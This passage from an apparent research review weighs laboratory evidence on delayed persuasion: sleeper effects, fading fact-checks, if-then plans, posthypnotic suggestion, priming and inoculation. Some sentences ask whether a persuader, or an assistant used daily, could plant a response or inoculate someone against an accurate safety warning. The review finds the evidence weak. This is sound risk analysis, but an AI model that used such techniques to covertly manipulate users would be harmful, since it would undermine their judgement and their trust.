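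In the first study, the researchers also removed the sensational word from the headlines at follow-up, so participants were rating different wording. Suppose a reader rates any headline ten points lower if it begins with "Shocking!". The rating will rise by ten points once the word is gone, even if the follow-up comes a minute later and the reader has forgotten nothing. To rule this out, some participants would have to see the sensational headline and then rate the plain one immediately.

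One of the later studies partly answers this objection. Before the follow-up rating, the researchers reminded some participants of the original headline, including the sensational word. Their belief still rose, so the missing word can't be the whole explanation. The result also counts against the idea that readers had forgotten the cue or stopped connecting it with the claim, because a reminder should then have restored their doubt. In a 1953 experiment by Herbert Kelman and Hovland, which Albarracín and colleagues cite, reminding people of the source did remove the sleeper effect. Differential decay fits the headline result better, since it allows for people remembering a cue that no longer influences them.

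Repetition could also explain a rise in belief, because people tend to find a claim more believable when they have seen it before. Participants who saw the plain headlines also saw them twice, so only a rise larger than theirs could be due to the discounting cue.

The researchers rightly used only true headlines to avoid planting false beliefs, but this limits what the studies can show about manipulation. Over 54 days, participants could have come across the same facts elsewhere, especially in the first study, where the headlines were about COVID-19. Participants may also have come to believe a claim more because they reconsidered it and found it sound. Petrova suggests that false claims would show a similar effect, but these studies did not test that.

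### Warnings and corrections that wear off

A warning label or fact-check can also act as a discounting cue, and researchers often describe its fading as a sleeper effect. The two can look identical in the group that received the correction. The difference lies in what people would have believed if the researchers had left them alone, as these invented scores for belief in a false claim show:

| Group | Right after | Two weeks later |
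|---|---|---|
| Already believe the claim, no correction | 50 | 50 |
| Already believe the claim, then read a correction | 30 | 45 |
| Have never heard the claim | 30 | 30 |
| Hear the claim for the first time, with a correction | 30 | 38 |

Belief rises in both corrected groups. In the second row, an old belief returns but never becomes stronger than it would have been without the correction. Only the last row shows an absolute sleeper effect, because people end up more convinced than those who never saw the claim.

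*Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (Grady, Ditto and Loftus, 2021) came close to testing for the effect in the last row. The researchers showed 541 Americans 15 political and general news headlines, three of which Grady had invented. Some participants saw a warning that covered each false headline until they clicked past it, some saw a label underneath it, and others learned that the headline was false only after they had rated it. At the end of the session, the researchers reminded everyone that the flagged headlines were made up. Two weeks later, 429 participants returned and rated the headlines again without warnings.

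At first, the early warning lowered belief in false stories that suited a participant's politics by 1.28 points on a five-point accuracy scale, compared with people who had not yet seen a warning. It lowered belief in false stories that went against their politics by 0.73 points. Two weeks later, people in all three groups gave the false headlines moderate ratings and again rated those that suited their politics as more accurate. When they then sorted the headlines into true and false, they called an average of 1.36 of the three false ones true.

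Grady and colleagues had expected the early warning to prevent a sleeper effect, because the earlier experiments had found growth only when the cue came last. One likely reason it didn't is that participants saw the headlines again, and a headline that reappears without its warning can persuade people afresh. In the six-week study of the four-day week, interviewers asked for an opinion without showing the article again, so any effect had to come from what people remembered. Participants in the headline study also saw most of the true headlines twice, but their ratings of those headlines did not change over time, so repetition alone didn't raise belief in everything.

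The study can't show whether the first exposure to the false headlines had a lasting persuasive effect, because no group saw them for the first time at the second session. It also had no group that never received a warning, so it can't show how much of the warnings' effect survived. The results establish that warnings wear off, but not that the discounted headlines gained influence of their own.

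One finding does suggest that people lose track of sources. A fifth of participants said they had seen at least one of the invented stories outside the survey, which was almost certainly impossible. Their belief in the stories also rose more than other participants' did. They may have remembered a headline and attributed it to a more respectable source, or they may have come to believe the story first and then assumed they had read it somewhere.

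The effects of correcting claims already in circulation also fade. Je Hoon Chae, Tim Groeling and Hyunjin Song ran two experiments with nearly 7,000 American adults. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Extend the power of a fact-check with accuracy prompts*, the first used real claims about politicians, and the second corrected two misleading claims, about Donald Trump cutting Medicare and Kamala Harris defunding the police. The effects weakened after about five to seven days. Yonsei Comm SSK's *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), a summary from Song's research group, reports that the decline began earlier and that most of the improvement was gone within two weeks.

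These results belong in the second row of the table. Many participants had probably heard such claims long before the experiment and could hear them again during it. As the effect of the correction faded, they may have gone back to what they already thought or picked the claim up again from the news, and neither explanation requires a message with a delayed effect.

In the second experiment, participants who were reminded to think about whether claims were accurate held on to the correction for up to two weeks. Song's group concludes that people still remembered the facts but no longer had them in mind, which largely fits the dissociation account. This result seems to conflict with the "Shocking!" study, where a reminder did not stop the rise, but that reminder only showed people a sensational word, which brings back a superficial reason for doubt. Asking people to think about accuracy invites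 them to judge the claim again.

### Repeated claims and the passage of time

The *illusory truth effect* is the tendency to find repeated claims more believable. It offers a separate test of the idea that people forget where they heard something. When a claim feels familiar but people can't remember its source, they may assume that they learned it somewhere reliable. If so, repetition should increase belief more as time passes and the source becomes harder to recall.

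Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, followed the effect for a month and preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. British participants first sorted 64 obscure trivia statements by topic, without judging whether they were true. They then rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true) in four sessions, each with 16 statements from the first list and 16 new ones. No one rated the same statement twice, so earlier ratings couldn't influence later ones. The analysis covered 567 people, 507 of whom provided usable data in the final session.

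| Delay | Repeated statements | New statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 |
| 1 day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 |
| 1 week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 |
| 1 month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 |

The effect shrank at every step, the opposite of what source dissociation predicts. After a month, about a fifth of the immediate difference remained. Ratings of new statements hardly changed, so the decline came from lower ratings of repeated statements. The share of participants who rated repeated statements higher on average than new ones fell from 75% immediately to 61% after a month. Henderson and colleagues think the results fit explanations based on familiarity or ease of reading, both of which fade.

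The influence of an earlier exposure was strongest immediately and then faded. This counts against the broader worry that any claim from a chat becomes more convincing once the person forgets where it came from. It does not directly test the sleeper effect, because the statements came without a discounting cue, meaning a reason to distrust them that could later wear off.

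## Laboratory tests of responses tied to a later cue

The best-supported way to produce a triggered response is an implementation intention, or if-then plan. Researchers usually give all participants the same goal, ask half to decide when and where they will act on it, and then count who does.

### A report on Christmas Eve

For *Implementation Intentions and Effective Goal Pursuit*, Gollwitzer and Brandstätter (1997) recruited 86 students in Munich a week before Christmas. All agreed to write an account of their Christmas Eve in the two days after it and to post it to the researchers. Half also chose a time and place for writing, such as right after breakfast in a quiet corner of the living room. They pictured the moment, silently told themselves they would write the account then, and noted their choice on the instruction sheet.

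Among the students whose reports the researchers could match to a group, 12 of 17 planners (71%) wrote within the two days, compared with 6 of the 19 others (32%). Ten of those 12 planners wrote on the day they had chosen. The students dated their own reports, but the postmarks also showed that planners were earlier. Planners posted their reports an average of 4.9 days after Christmas Eve, compared with 12.6 days for the others.

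These percentages leave out more than half of the students, because only 39 of the 86 sent in a report and three of those forgot the code that identified their group. If each group began with 43 students, then 28% of all planners and 14% of the others are known to have written on time. That is still a two-to-one difference, but with groups this small it would arise by chance about one time in nine. Planners were also no more likely than the others to send a report. They mostly wrote it sooner, as one would expect if a plan sets when people act without making them want to act more.

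An earlier study in the same paper found a larger gap but had a weaker design. Students completed 62% of the difficult Christmas projects they already had a plan for and 22% of the others. But they had chosen which projects to plan, and they tended to plan the ones that mattered more to them.

### Reacting quickly and noticing the cue

To measure how quickly a plan takes effect, Gollwitzer and Brandstätter showed 60 men a video of someone making hostile remarks about foreigners. The men marked the best moments to object, and one group also told themselves "I will speak up here!" at each mark. After a short unrelated task, they all watched the remarks again, mixed with new ones, and could stop the tape to argue back. Those who had made the plan stopped it an average of 4.8 seconds from their marks, compared with 6.0 seconds for the others. The difference is small and only just statistically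 significant. The men didn't know that the researchers had recorded their marks, so those with a plan were probably not just trying to look consistent.

To be a good trigger, a plan must work even when people aren't paying full attention. In 2001 Brandstätter, Lengfelder and Gollwitzer tested plans on people with little attention to spare, including patients with schizophrenia, people in heroin withdrawal, and students doing two tasks at once. Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer (2005) report in *The Interplay Between Goal Intentions and Implementation Intentions* that mental load did not affect how well the plans worked.

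In the coupon experiment described earlier, 80% of those who had planned how to collect the coupon did so, compared with 50% of those who had planned how to spend it. Prestwich and colleagues report that faster recognition of words about the route accounted for this gap. That link is statistical, and it could arise partly because keener participants both recognised the words faster and remembered the coupon. Prestwich and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people heard different sounds in each ear and the cue from their plan was highly distracting.

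The evidence that people can respond to a cue they haven't consciously seen is more indirect. Sheeran and colleagues describe an experiment in which people planned to tell a rude experimenter what they thought of her. After her picture flashed up too briefly for them to notice, they reacted faster to negative adjectives and more slowly to positive ones. The researchers measured these reactions to words, not whether people carried out their plan.

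*More than planned* (2018) adds that planned responses are hard to control, but that researchers have paid surprisingly little attention to situations the plan did not specify. This matters for anyone who would use a plan as a trigger. For example, an official who has planned to sign any request that mentions an "earlier approval" might also sign one that mentions a "previous authorisation", or might stop to read it.

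### When the goal is weak or absent

Sheeran and colleagues asked 85 British undergraduates how many hours they intended to study outside class on each day of the coming week. Half of them then wrote down where and when they would study. A week later, students with average intentions, a little under three hours a day, reported studying about 45 minutes more a day if they had made a plan. Among students who intended to study about an hour and a half a day, the gain was about 20 minutes and not statistically significant.

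The researchers conclude that a plan does not help people with weak goals. But "weak" here meant a modest target, and a student who aims for an hour and a half has less to gain from planning than one who aims for four hours. The students also reported their own hours.

In their second experiment, the puzzle study described earlier, they manipulated the goal itself. They told all the students to be accurate. Half the students first searched a grid of letters for words about speed, and the other half first searched for neutral words.

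| Plan | Average time per puzzle after neutral words | Average time per puzzle after speed words |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated plan | 6.1 seconds | 6.6 seconds |
| Plan to answer quickly | 5.4 seconds | 4.0 seconds |

The plan cut the time per puzzle by 2.6 seconds among students who had searched for speed words and by 0.7 seconds among the rest. Only the larger reduction was statistically significant, so the paper concluded that the plan worked only when the goal was active. But with 40 students in four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real reduction of 0.7 seconds. It also relied on words in a puzzle to activate a goal without people noticing, and findings from this type of method have since often failed to replicate.

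Other results are consistent with the goal playing a role but don't show how large that role is. In a 1997 study of breast self-examination cited by Sheeran and colleagues, 64% of the women who made a plan carried out the examination, including every planner with a strong intention. In a 1999 study of healthy eating, planning helped regardless of how strong the goal was, but almost all participants had a strong goal.

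Plans can occasionally take effect too early. Sheeran and colleagues retell the case of a man who decided to buy a magazine at the end of the day and pictured the shelves he would need to check. Hours before he meant to go, he crossed the street near the newsstand and found himself standing in front of it. He did want the magazine, so the plan still matched his goal. None of these experiments tested whether a plan takes effect when the person has already met its goal.

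### Other people's plans and longer delays

People can follow a plan that someone else composed. In the Christmas study, the researchers asked for a plan and students filled in the details. In the puzzle study, the researchers supplied the whole plan, and students only had to repeat it to themselves. Gollwitzer and Brandstätter infer that it hardly matters whether a plan is a person's own idea or someone else's, but they base this on a comparison of two separate studies.

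In all of these experiments, participants knew the plan and had accepted the task it served, and none carried out a plan they had not agreed to.

People can perform worse with a plan, even one they accept. In the experiment with the hostile video, judges rated how convincing the men's arguments were on a four-point scale. Planners scored higher than the others among men interested in the subject (2.8 versus 2.3), but lower among men with little interest (2.4 versus 2.7). Gollwitzer and Brandstätter suggest that the plan tied the less interested men to poor arguments when they should have stayed flexible.

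The puzzles came within minutes of the plan, the study hours within a week, and the Christmas reports within about nine days. A plan that someone else hoped to exploit might have to last for months without the person rehearsing it or acting on it, and these experiments provide little evidence on whether it would.

### Posthypnotic suggestion

A *posthypnotic suggestion* is a request, made during hypnosis, that the person do something after the hypnosis ends, usually when a cue appears. The hypnotist often also suggests that the person forget the request. If this worked reliably, it would be much closer than an if-then plan to a triggered response installed by someone else.

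A 1954 experiment by Fisher gave an early reason to doubt that a cue alone triggers the suggested response. He told 13 hypnotised people to scratch their right ear whenever they heard the word "psychology". When a colleague came in and the conversation turned informal, nine of those who had been scratching stopped responding to the word. Seven started again once Fisher hinted that the experiment had resumed. The participants seemed to be responding to what the hypnotist wanted at that moment.

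Orne, Sheehan and Evans (1968), in *Occurrence of posthypnotic behavior outside the experimental setting*, suspected that Fisher's participants had sensibly assumed the suggestion applied only during the experiment. They told 17 excellent hypnotic subjects that for the next 48 hours their right hand would touch their forehead whenever they heard the word "experiment". The main test took place in the waiting room, where a secretary used the word in conversation as participants left and again when they arrived the next day.

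For comparison, 14 people who could not be hypnotised pretended to be. They were on the lookout for tricks, so they would have touched their foreheads too if they had thought the secretary was part of the test. Five of the 17 hypnotised people responded to her on both days, and none of the pretenders did. When the hypnotist casually used the word a few minutes later, all but one of the pretenders responded.

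This is the best evidence in these studies that a cue can work away from the person who set it up. But 12 of the 17 did not respond consistently, even though the researchers had picked them from a large sample for their exceptional response to hypnosis. The secretary also knew which group some people belonged to, which may have affected how she used the word or what she recorded. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant.

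*Posthypnotic Responding Away from the Hypnotic Setting* (Barnier and McConkey, 1998) compared posthypnotic suggestion with a plain request, a comparison that Orne's design lacked. The researchers wanted highly hypnotisable people to post them one card every day. According to Cosmic Pancakes' *Amanda Barnier Interview*, those given the suggestion took home a stack of 150 postcards. In the first experiment, people who received a plain request sent more cards than people who received a posthypnotic suggestion. In the second, hypnotised people sent more than people pretending to be hypnotised, but about as many as people who had never been hypnotised and were just asked. People also sent more cards if the task had an end date.

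Hypnosis therefore had an effect that pretending did not, but an ordinary request had at least as large an effect. Similarly, in a later study by Tobis and Kihlstrom (2010), highly suggestible people responded no more to posthypnotic cues than to ordinary ones.

### Hypnosis and plans side by side

Posthypnotic suggestion appeared to have a strong effect in one experiment. In *The Effect of Posthypnotic Suggestion, Hypnotic Suggestibility, and Goal Intentions on Adherence*, Carvalho, Mazzoni and colleagues (2008) asked 68 highly suggestible students in Rome to take a placebo pill every day for three weeks. Some planned a time and place for taking it, and some were told under hypnosis that the thought of the pill would come to mind at the right moment. The share who returned an empty container was 11% with neither method, 67% with the plan alone, 80% with the suggestion alone and 90% with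 both.

The contrast looks large partly because missing even one pill counted as failure. Students who had neither method still took about 90% of their pills. Students could also have thrown away untaken pills to please the researchers.

For a task that was harder to fake, the researchers next asked 124 students of varying suggestibility to run on the spot for five minutes a day, take their pulse and email a report. Neither the plan nor the suggestion helped overall, but highly suggestible students sent more emails when given the suggestion. The least suggestible sent fewer, perhaps because they wanted to prove that hypnosis didn't work on them.

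Three of the researchers, Carvalho, Mazzoni and Kirsch, then ran a larger study with 323 students in Lisbon, described in *The Effect of Posthypnotic Suggestion and Task Difficulty on Adherence*. Each student had to send a daily text message for 21 days, either rating their mood or reporting on the same exercise. Those who received the posthypnotic suggestion sent an average of 12.5 messages, and those who did not sent 14.7. This time, suggestibility made no reliable difference. Making an if-then plan, by choosing a time and place beforehand, didn't help either, even though the study was large enough to detect a small effect.

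On the first day, 86% of the students sent a message, and by the end of the three weeks 52% did. Acting on the request every day gave students far more reminders of it than someone waiting for a single distant cue would have.

### Words about old age

*Behavioural priming* is the claim that exposure to an idea can change what people do without their noticing the influence. It requires neither a plan nor hypnosis. In the best-known example, from Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996), students unscrambled sentences containing words related to old age. When they left, they walked down the hallway more slowly than students who had seen neutral words. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), a critical review, puts the effect at *d* = 1.04 in one experiment and 0.79 in a repetition. These effects are very large for exposure to a few words, and each experiment had only 30 participants.

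In *Behavioral Priming*, Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012) repeated the procedure with 120 students in Brussels, timing them with hidden infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. Students who had seen the old-age words took 6.27 seconds to walk the distance, and the others took 6.39 seconds. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction from the expected slowing.

Doyen and colleagues then tested whether the people running the experiment could have caused the original result. They recruited ten experimenters, told half of them that the words would slow people down and told the other half that the words would speed people up. The sensors recorded these average times for 50 new participants:

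| What the experimenter expected | After old-age words | After neutral words |
|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | 6.95 seconds | 6.52 seconds |
| Faster walking | 6.07 seconds | 6.01 seconds |

The old-age words appeared to slow people only when the experimenter expected them to walk more slowly. These experimenters' participants also walked more slowly after neutral words, so the experimenters may have changed the pace of the whole session. Expectations also seem to have biased the stopwatch timing. Experimenters who expected the old-age words to speed people up recorded clearly faster times after those words, but the sensors did not confirm the difference.

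This shows how expectations could produce such a result, but not that they did in 1996. Bargh replied that the original experimenter had not known which words each student received. Even if he is right, that does not explain why the larger and better-measured experiment found no effect.

Other replication attempts have had mixed results. FORRT's *Automaticity of social behavior*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two attempts and counts both as failures. Replication Index includes looser tests and reports more varied results. A 2011 test found slower walking (*d* = 0.70). Two tests in 1998 found differences about a quarter to a third as large as the original ones, too small to be significant, but these were reported as part of a different discovery about when priming reverses. In 2012, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman urged priming researchers to settle the matter with rigorous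 replications of their own, but the collaboration he proposed never happened.

Even if the walking effect had been reliable, it would have been weak evidence that a later cue can trigger a response, because students walked down the hallway right after reading the words, with no delay or later cue. Conscious goals can also override priming where it does seem to work. In a 1998 experiment that Sheeran and colleagues describe, words about helpfulness affected whether people picked up pens the experimenter had dropped, but people told to hurry were much less likely to stop.

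### Does consent explain the difference?

If-then plans have produced the most reliable effects of the three methods. They are also the only method in which people knowingly adopt both the goal and the response, so consent to the goal is an obvious explanation for the difference.

The postcard experiment supports the view that these responses depend on the person's willingness. The task was the same whether people received a hypnotic suggestion or a plain request. The request relied only on willingness, and it worked at least as well as hypnosis. But the hypnotised people had also volunteered, so the experiment did not compare people who consented with people who did not.

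Priming is a less useful comparison because it differs from planning in too many ways. Someone with a plan knows what to do and when. For priming to work, a student who reads "grey" has to associate it with old age, associate old age with slowness, and then walk more slowly, all without noticing. Priming may be unreliable because these steps are so loosely connected, whether or not the student has consented.

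A person's consent is clearly not enough to make a plan work. The plan also needs a cue that the person will recognise and an act they can perform well. The Lisbon students agreed to the task, and many chose a time and place for it, but after three weeks almost half had stopped sending messages. The men with little interest in the video's subject followed their plans and argued worse.

The five people who kept touching their foreheads weaken the claim that consent to a specific goal is always necessary. They had agreed to be hypnotized and had no obvious reason to perform for a secretary. Three of them had also passed every check, including one that they remembered nothing of the session. In those three, the hypnotist deliberately produced a response that lasted overnight and appeared on cue, and they seemed not to know why. This result nearly passes the four tests for the strong version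 of the risk, but it involved three carefully selected people, a delay of about a day and a harmless gesture. It is not evidence that they would have done something they objected to.

Where consent does matter, it need not be fully informed. The Munich students made their plans and kept to them believing that they were helping with a demographic study of leisure, when the experiment was really about planning. Few would have minded this mild deception. None of these experiments tested the danger itself, which would require giving people a plan whose real purpose conflicted with their goals and seeing whether they still followed it when the cue appeared.

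## Laboratory tests of resistance built in advance

In inoculation experiments, the cue is an attack on a belief, and researchers measure how much of the belief survives with and without an earlier refutation.

### The first experiment

William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published the first test in 1961. They wanted beliefs that students had never heard anyone question, so they chose health truisms, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal and that mental illness is not contagious. Vinson's thesis *Resistance to Persuasion* (1978) reviews McGuire's experiments, including this one.

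In the first session, students worked on defences of several truisms. A supportive defence gave reasons for the belief. A refutational defence raised arguments against the belief and answered them. Some students read a finished defence, and others had to write their own from an outline or a few prompts. Two days later they read an attack that developed the same opposing arguments in full, and then rated each belief on a 15-point scale. These are the averages across the reading and writing versions:

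| Defence | Belief without an attack | Belief after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 6.6 |
| Supportive | 14.3 | 7.4 |
| Refutational | 13.9 | 10.3 |

The attack lowered undefended beliefs by 6 points. After a refutational defence, belief ended 2.3 points below its normal level, so the defence prevented about 60% of the drop. The supportive defence prevented only about 13%, although it had produced the strongest belief beforehand. A survey taken before the attack would therefore have wrongly rated the supportive defence as the better of the two.

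McGuire (1961) found an even wider gap between survey ratings of a belief and how well it held up under attack in a companion experiment, described in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*. In a single two-hour session, 168 students read all the messages. Those who read only a refutational defence rated the belief at 11.3, lower than the 12.4 of students who had read nothing about it. But when an attack with the same arguments followed, belief was 12.2 with the defence and 9.9 without it. McGuire called this "latent resistance". The 11.3 rating comes from only 24 students and may be low by chance, but there is no sign that the defence had strengthened the belief before the attack.

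The defence also protected only against arguments it had mentioned. When the attack used new ones, belief fell to just under 10, the same as with no defence. Adding a supportive text to the refutation largely fixed this, keeping belief at about 11.5 against new arguments.

McGuire's early reports left out much of the statistical detail that researchers now expect. He also gave each student different treatments for different truisms, and those treatments could have interfered with one another. *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered replication, fixed both problems. Each of its 679 Dutch students received a single type of defence for two beliefs, one about the benefits of antibiotics and one about the importance of investing in education. The students faced the attack two to seven days later.

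Belief fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.22 among those with no defence and 2.40 among those given a supportive defence. Inoculation therefore prevented a little over a third of the fall, clearly less than in 1961. For antibiotics, the only topic kept from the original study, the difference between inoculated and undefended students was small and not significant (falls of 1.06 and 1.40 points). Fransen and colleagues suggest that the 60-year-old texts may have become less credible.

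They also dropped the 188 students who scored below 10 on either belief after the first session. This limited the test to strongly held beliefs, but the students had already read the defences by then. If an inoculation essay planted doubts in some readers, this rule would have removed those with the most doubt.

### Whether resistance grows

McGuire expected the growth in resistance described earlier to help mainly against attacks that the original defence had not covered.

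His results fit this at first. The defence failed completely against new arguments when the attack came straight away. In another experiment with a one-week gap, students who had read refutations of different arguments ended at 8.7, compared with 5.7 for undefended students. In 1962 he tested several delays directly. According to Vinson, protection against new arguments was significantly stronger after two days than immediately. Protection against the arguments that had been refuted hardly changed over two days but had weakened significantly after seven.

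The two-day rise is the closest result in these experiments to a dormant effect, because it happened without any further message. Later evidence has not supported it well. In 1978, Pryor and Steinfatt repeated McGuire's method with beliefs of varying strength and gaps of zero and seven days between defence and attack. For strongly held beliefs, every type of defence gave complete protection, so the differences McGuire had found disappeared. For weakly held beliefs, refuting arguments other than those used in the attack helped only when the attack was immediate, the opposite of what McGuire's account predicts.

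Maertens and colleagues found a steep early decline, which also counts against a period of growth. But their text and game experiments took no measurements between the first day and the eighth or ninth, so they would miss a brief peak on the second day, as would Pryor and Steinfatt's design.

### How fast a text, a game and a video wear off

Maertens and colleagues ran five preregistered experiments with 11,759 people in total. The text experiment, with 1,825 people, used the message described earlier about scientific agreement on climate change. Participants estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, and the attack was a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree. Without inoculation, the petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80%. Among people who had just read the inoculation text, the average estimate rose from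 85% to 92% even though they also saw the petition.

In the game, *Bad News*, players create and spread misinformation on an imaginary social network to learn six common techniques, such as stoking polarisation. Afterwards, players rated the reliability of misleading posts. The video explained how emotional language can mislead, and viewers then tried to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones. Some participants received a booster (a second treatment) after eight or nine days. The table gives the effect size *d* relative to people who received no inoculation. The video figures come from the largest experiment.

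| Treatment | Immediately | 8–9 days | 29 days | 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text lost almost half its effect in eight days but only a little more over the next three weeks. The game started out just as strong and faded faster, although the 674 people in that experiment were too few to rule out a small lasting effect. The video was weak from the start but kept 78% of its effect for a month. (In their discussion, Maertens and colleagues write that the video's effect lost significance within two weeks, which doesn't match this result or their own abstract.)

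According to Maertens and colleagues, the text's effect lasted longer than the game's because people may remember a specific fact, and recognise an attack on it, more easily than they remember a general technique. This doesn't explain the result for the video, which also taught a general technique.

In every experiment, people who did better on a multiple-choice test of the treatment's content also resisted misinformation better, which supports their memory account. A second reading of the text improved memory considerably (*d* = 0.74 compared with a single reading) but did not change motivation. In the game experiment, motivation had no significant direct link with how people rated the posts.

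Remembering the content clearly helps, but two results indicate that something else must matter too. The second game also improved players' memory, yet it did not produce significant protection at 29 days. Among the video boosters, repeating the original video improved memory slightly more than showing a new video that went over the lesson again, but the new video gave much more protection (0.44 versus 0.25). Seeing the lesson explained in a second way may be what helped. Motivation can't be ruled out either, since none of the boosters raised it.

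### Better judgement or more suspicion

Someone who rates false posts as less reliable after playing *Bad News* may have learned to recognise them, or may have become more suspicious of all posts. Researchers need to know how people rate true posts to distinguish between these explanations.

Suppose someone judges 100 true and 100 false headlines. The *hit rate* is the share of true headlines that they call true, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of false headlines that they call true. These invented figures show two ways in which a game could change their answers:

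| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 80% | 40% | 140 |
| After, with better judgement | 80% | 20% | 160 |
| After, with more suspicion | 60% | 20% | 140 |

In both cases, the person believes half as many false headlines as before, so a study that measured only belief in false headlines would show the same success. But in the bottom row, the person also rejects 20 more true headlines and is right no more often than before.

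A standard measure of discrimination is *d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Before the game, *d′* is 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.1. It rises to about 1.7 with better judgement but stays at about 1.1 with more suspicion.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. Participants had rated headlines on a scale, so the researchers could treat each point on the scale as the dividing line between "true" and "false" and calculate what share of the true headlines and what share of the false ones were rated false. When the true and false headlines were comparable, the games made people more likely to call any headline false but did not make them better at telling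 the two kinds apart.

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) supported the same conclusion with new data. Four teams of Canadian psychology students each repeated a 2020 experiment on *Bad News*, with 353 participants altogether. The original used 18 false tweets and only 3 true ones, too few to reliably measure the game's effect on belief in true news. The students used 24 false tweets and 8 true ones. Playing the game lowered belief in false tweets by *d* = 0.58 and in true tweets by *d* = 0.51. One team found a slightly larger drop for false tweets, but across all four teams the game did not improve players' ability to tell true tweets from false ones. The data favoured no improvement over some improvement by about eight to one.

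Three quarters of the tweets were false, so players had some reason to grow suspicious. Even so, a game that taught them to recognise false tweets should have lowered belief in false tweets much more than in true ones.

The games' developers have responded by changing the treatment. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, by Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, including *Bad News* creators Roozenbeek and van der Linden, acknowledges that the games may have unintended effects and reports that adding feedback exercises improves people's ability to tell true from false. This is a useful answer, but it concedes part of the criticism because it concerns a game with feedback exercises added. Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2024) also made discernment a research question in *Gamified inoculation reduces susceptibility to misinformation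 from political ingroups*. A later review, *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions*, still describes researchers as divided.

The criticism applies to the game that Maertens and colleagues tested, where the main measure was how reliable people found misinformation. It applies less to their other treatments, because general suspicion would not make people raise their estimate of scientific agreement, and the video experiments compared ratings of manipulative and neutral posts.

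### Inoculation against accurate information

McGuire's refutations could work without being accurate. At the end of the two-hour session, he told the students that he had prepared the messages as propaganda, without necessarily considering the evidence or expert opinion.

None of these experiments deliberately prepared people to reject an accurate warning and then gave them that warning. The closest evidence is an unintended effect in the Canadian replications, where a game designed to protect people from falsehoods made them doubt true tweets almost as much as false ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite a similar result from 2020, in which a general warning about misleading content on social media lowered belief in both true and false headlines. They argue that doubting true information can do more harm than believing something false, for example when people refuse a vaccine because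 they distrust sound evidence for it.

Broad suspicion of this kind could just as easily turn people against the persuader's own claims. Refuting particular arguments is more precise, and McGuire's results suggest that it could protect a false belief from a particular correction, though they don't show how well. His attacks were single essays that students read once, and he warned against assuming that the same defences would hold when friends or a physically present authority figure challenged the belief. An accurate correction may also come with evidence that people can check, and may reach them more than once.

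Inoculation is also more limited than a triggered response in the usual sense, because it helps people keep a belief they already have. Someone who wanted an official to ignore a safety warning would first need the official to believe the system was safe, and would have to foresee roughly what the warning would say. Inoculation would then make the official less likely to change their mind when the warning arrived, but it would not cause them to take some new action.

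The laboratory evidence covers about a month, by which time a single text had lost more than 60% of its effect. An assistant that someone uses every day could repeat the lesson, and Maertens and colleagues' booster results suggest that repetition might help. But this would be continued persuasion, which a researcher could observe as it happened. It would not show that one conversation has an effect that stays dormant for months.

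People may not notice the influence when it takes effect. McGuire's students thought they were helping to develop a test of analytical thinking for government jobs, but the refutations still protected their beliefs. In a 1962 experiment that Vinson describes, McGuire and Papageorgis told some students that an attack was coming. The warning strengthened supportive defences but added nothing to refutational ones, so a refutation can work without an explicit warning. In the one-week experiment, students who had read refutations of the attack's arguments rated the credibility of those arguments at 45 out of 70, compared with 54 among undefended students, so they probably just thought the attack was weak.

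The participants had still read the refutation openly, and protection tends to be strongest in people who remember what they read. Someone who dismisses a warning because they read a refutation of it earlier may therefore be able to say where they read it, and could check whether it was sound.

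## Effect sizes in meta-analyses and replications

Experiments on each of these effects have produced conflicting results, and any single result may be due to chance. A *meta-analysis* combines many experiments into one average, giving more weight to those that measured the effect more precisely. The averages below are in units of *d* or Hedges' *g*, which is *d* adjusted slightly for sample size.

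| Literature | Tests | Average effect | Correction for publication bias | Delay covered | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper effect | 72 data sets | 0.08 rise over time, the same as in unexposed people | None, only a check with graphs | 18 days on average | About 0.25 if the cue comes last and people think about the message |
| If-then plans | 642 tests | 0.36 overall, 0.27 for behaviour | Overall figure becomes 0.35 or 0.15, depending on the method | 1 week to 24 months in a review of diet studies | Strong motivation, an if-then format, rehearsal |
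| Inoculation | 42 studies | 0.36 for disbelief in misinformation, 0.20 for telling true from false | None in these figures | About a month in the longest recent experiments | People remember the content |
| Behavioural priming | 351 studies | 0.37 | Little change, but independent replications average zero | Usually minutes | Stronger for goals that people value |
| Illusory truth | 182 studies | 0.37 | Already included | From none to over a week | No clear sign that the claim is false |

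Four of the five literatures have an average of 0.36 or 0.37, but those averages deserve very different amounts of trust.

### How small studies inflate an average

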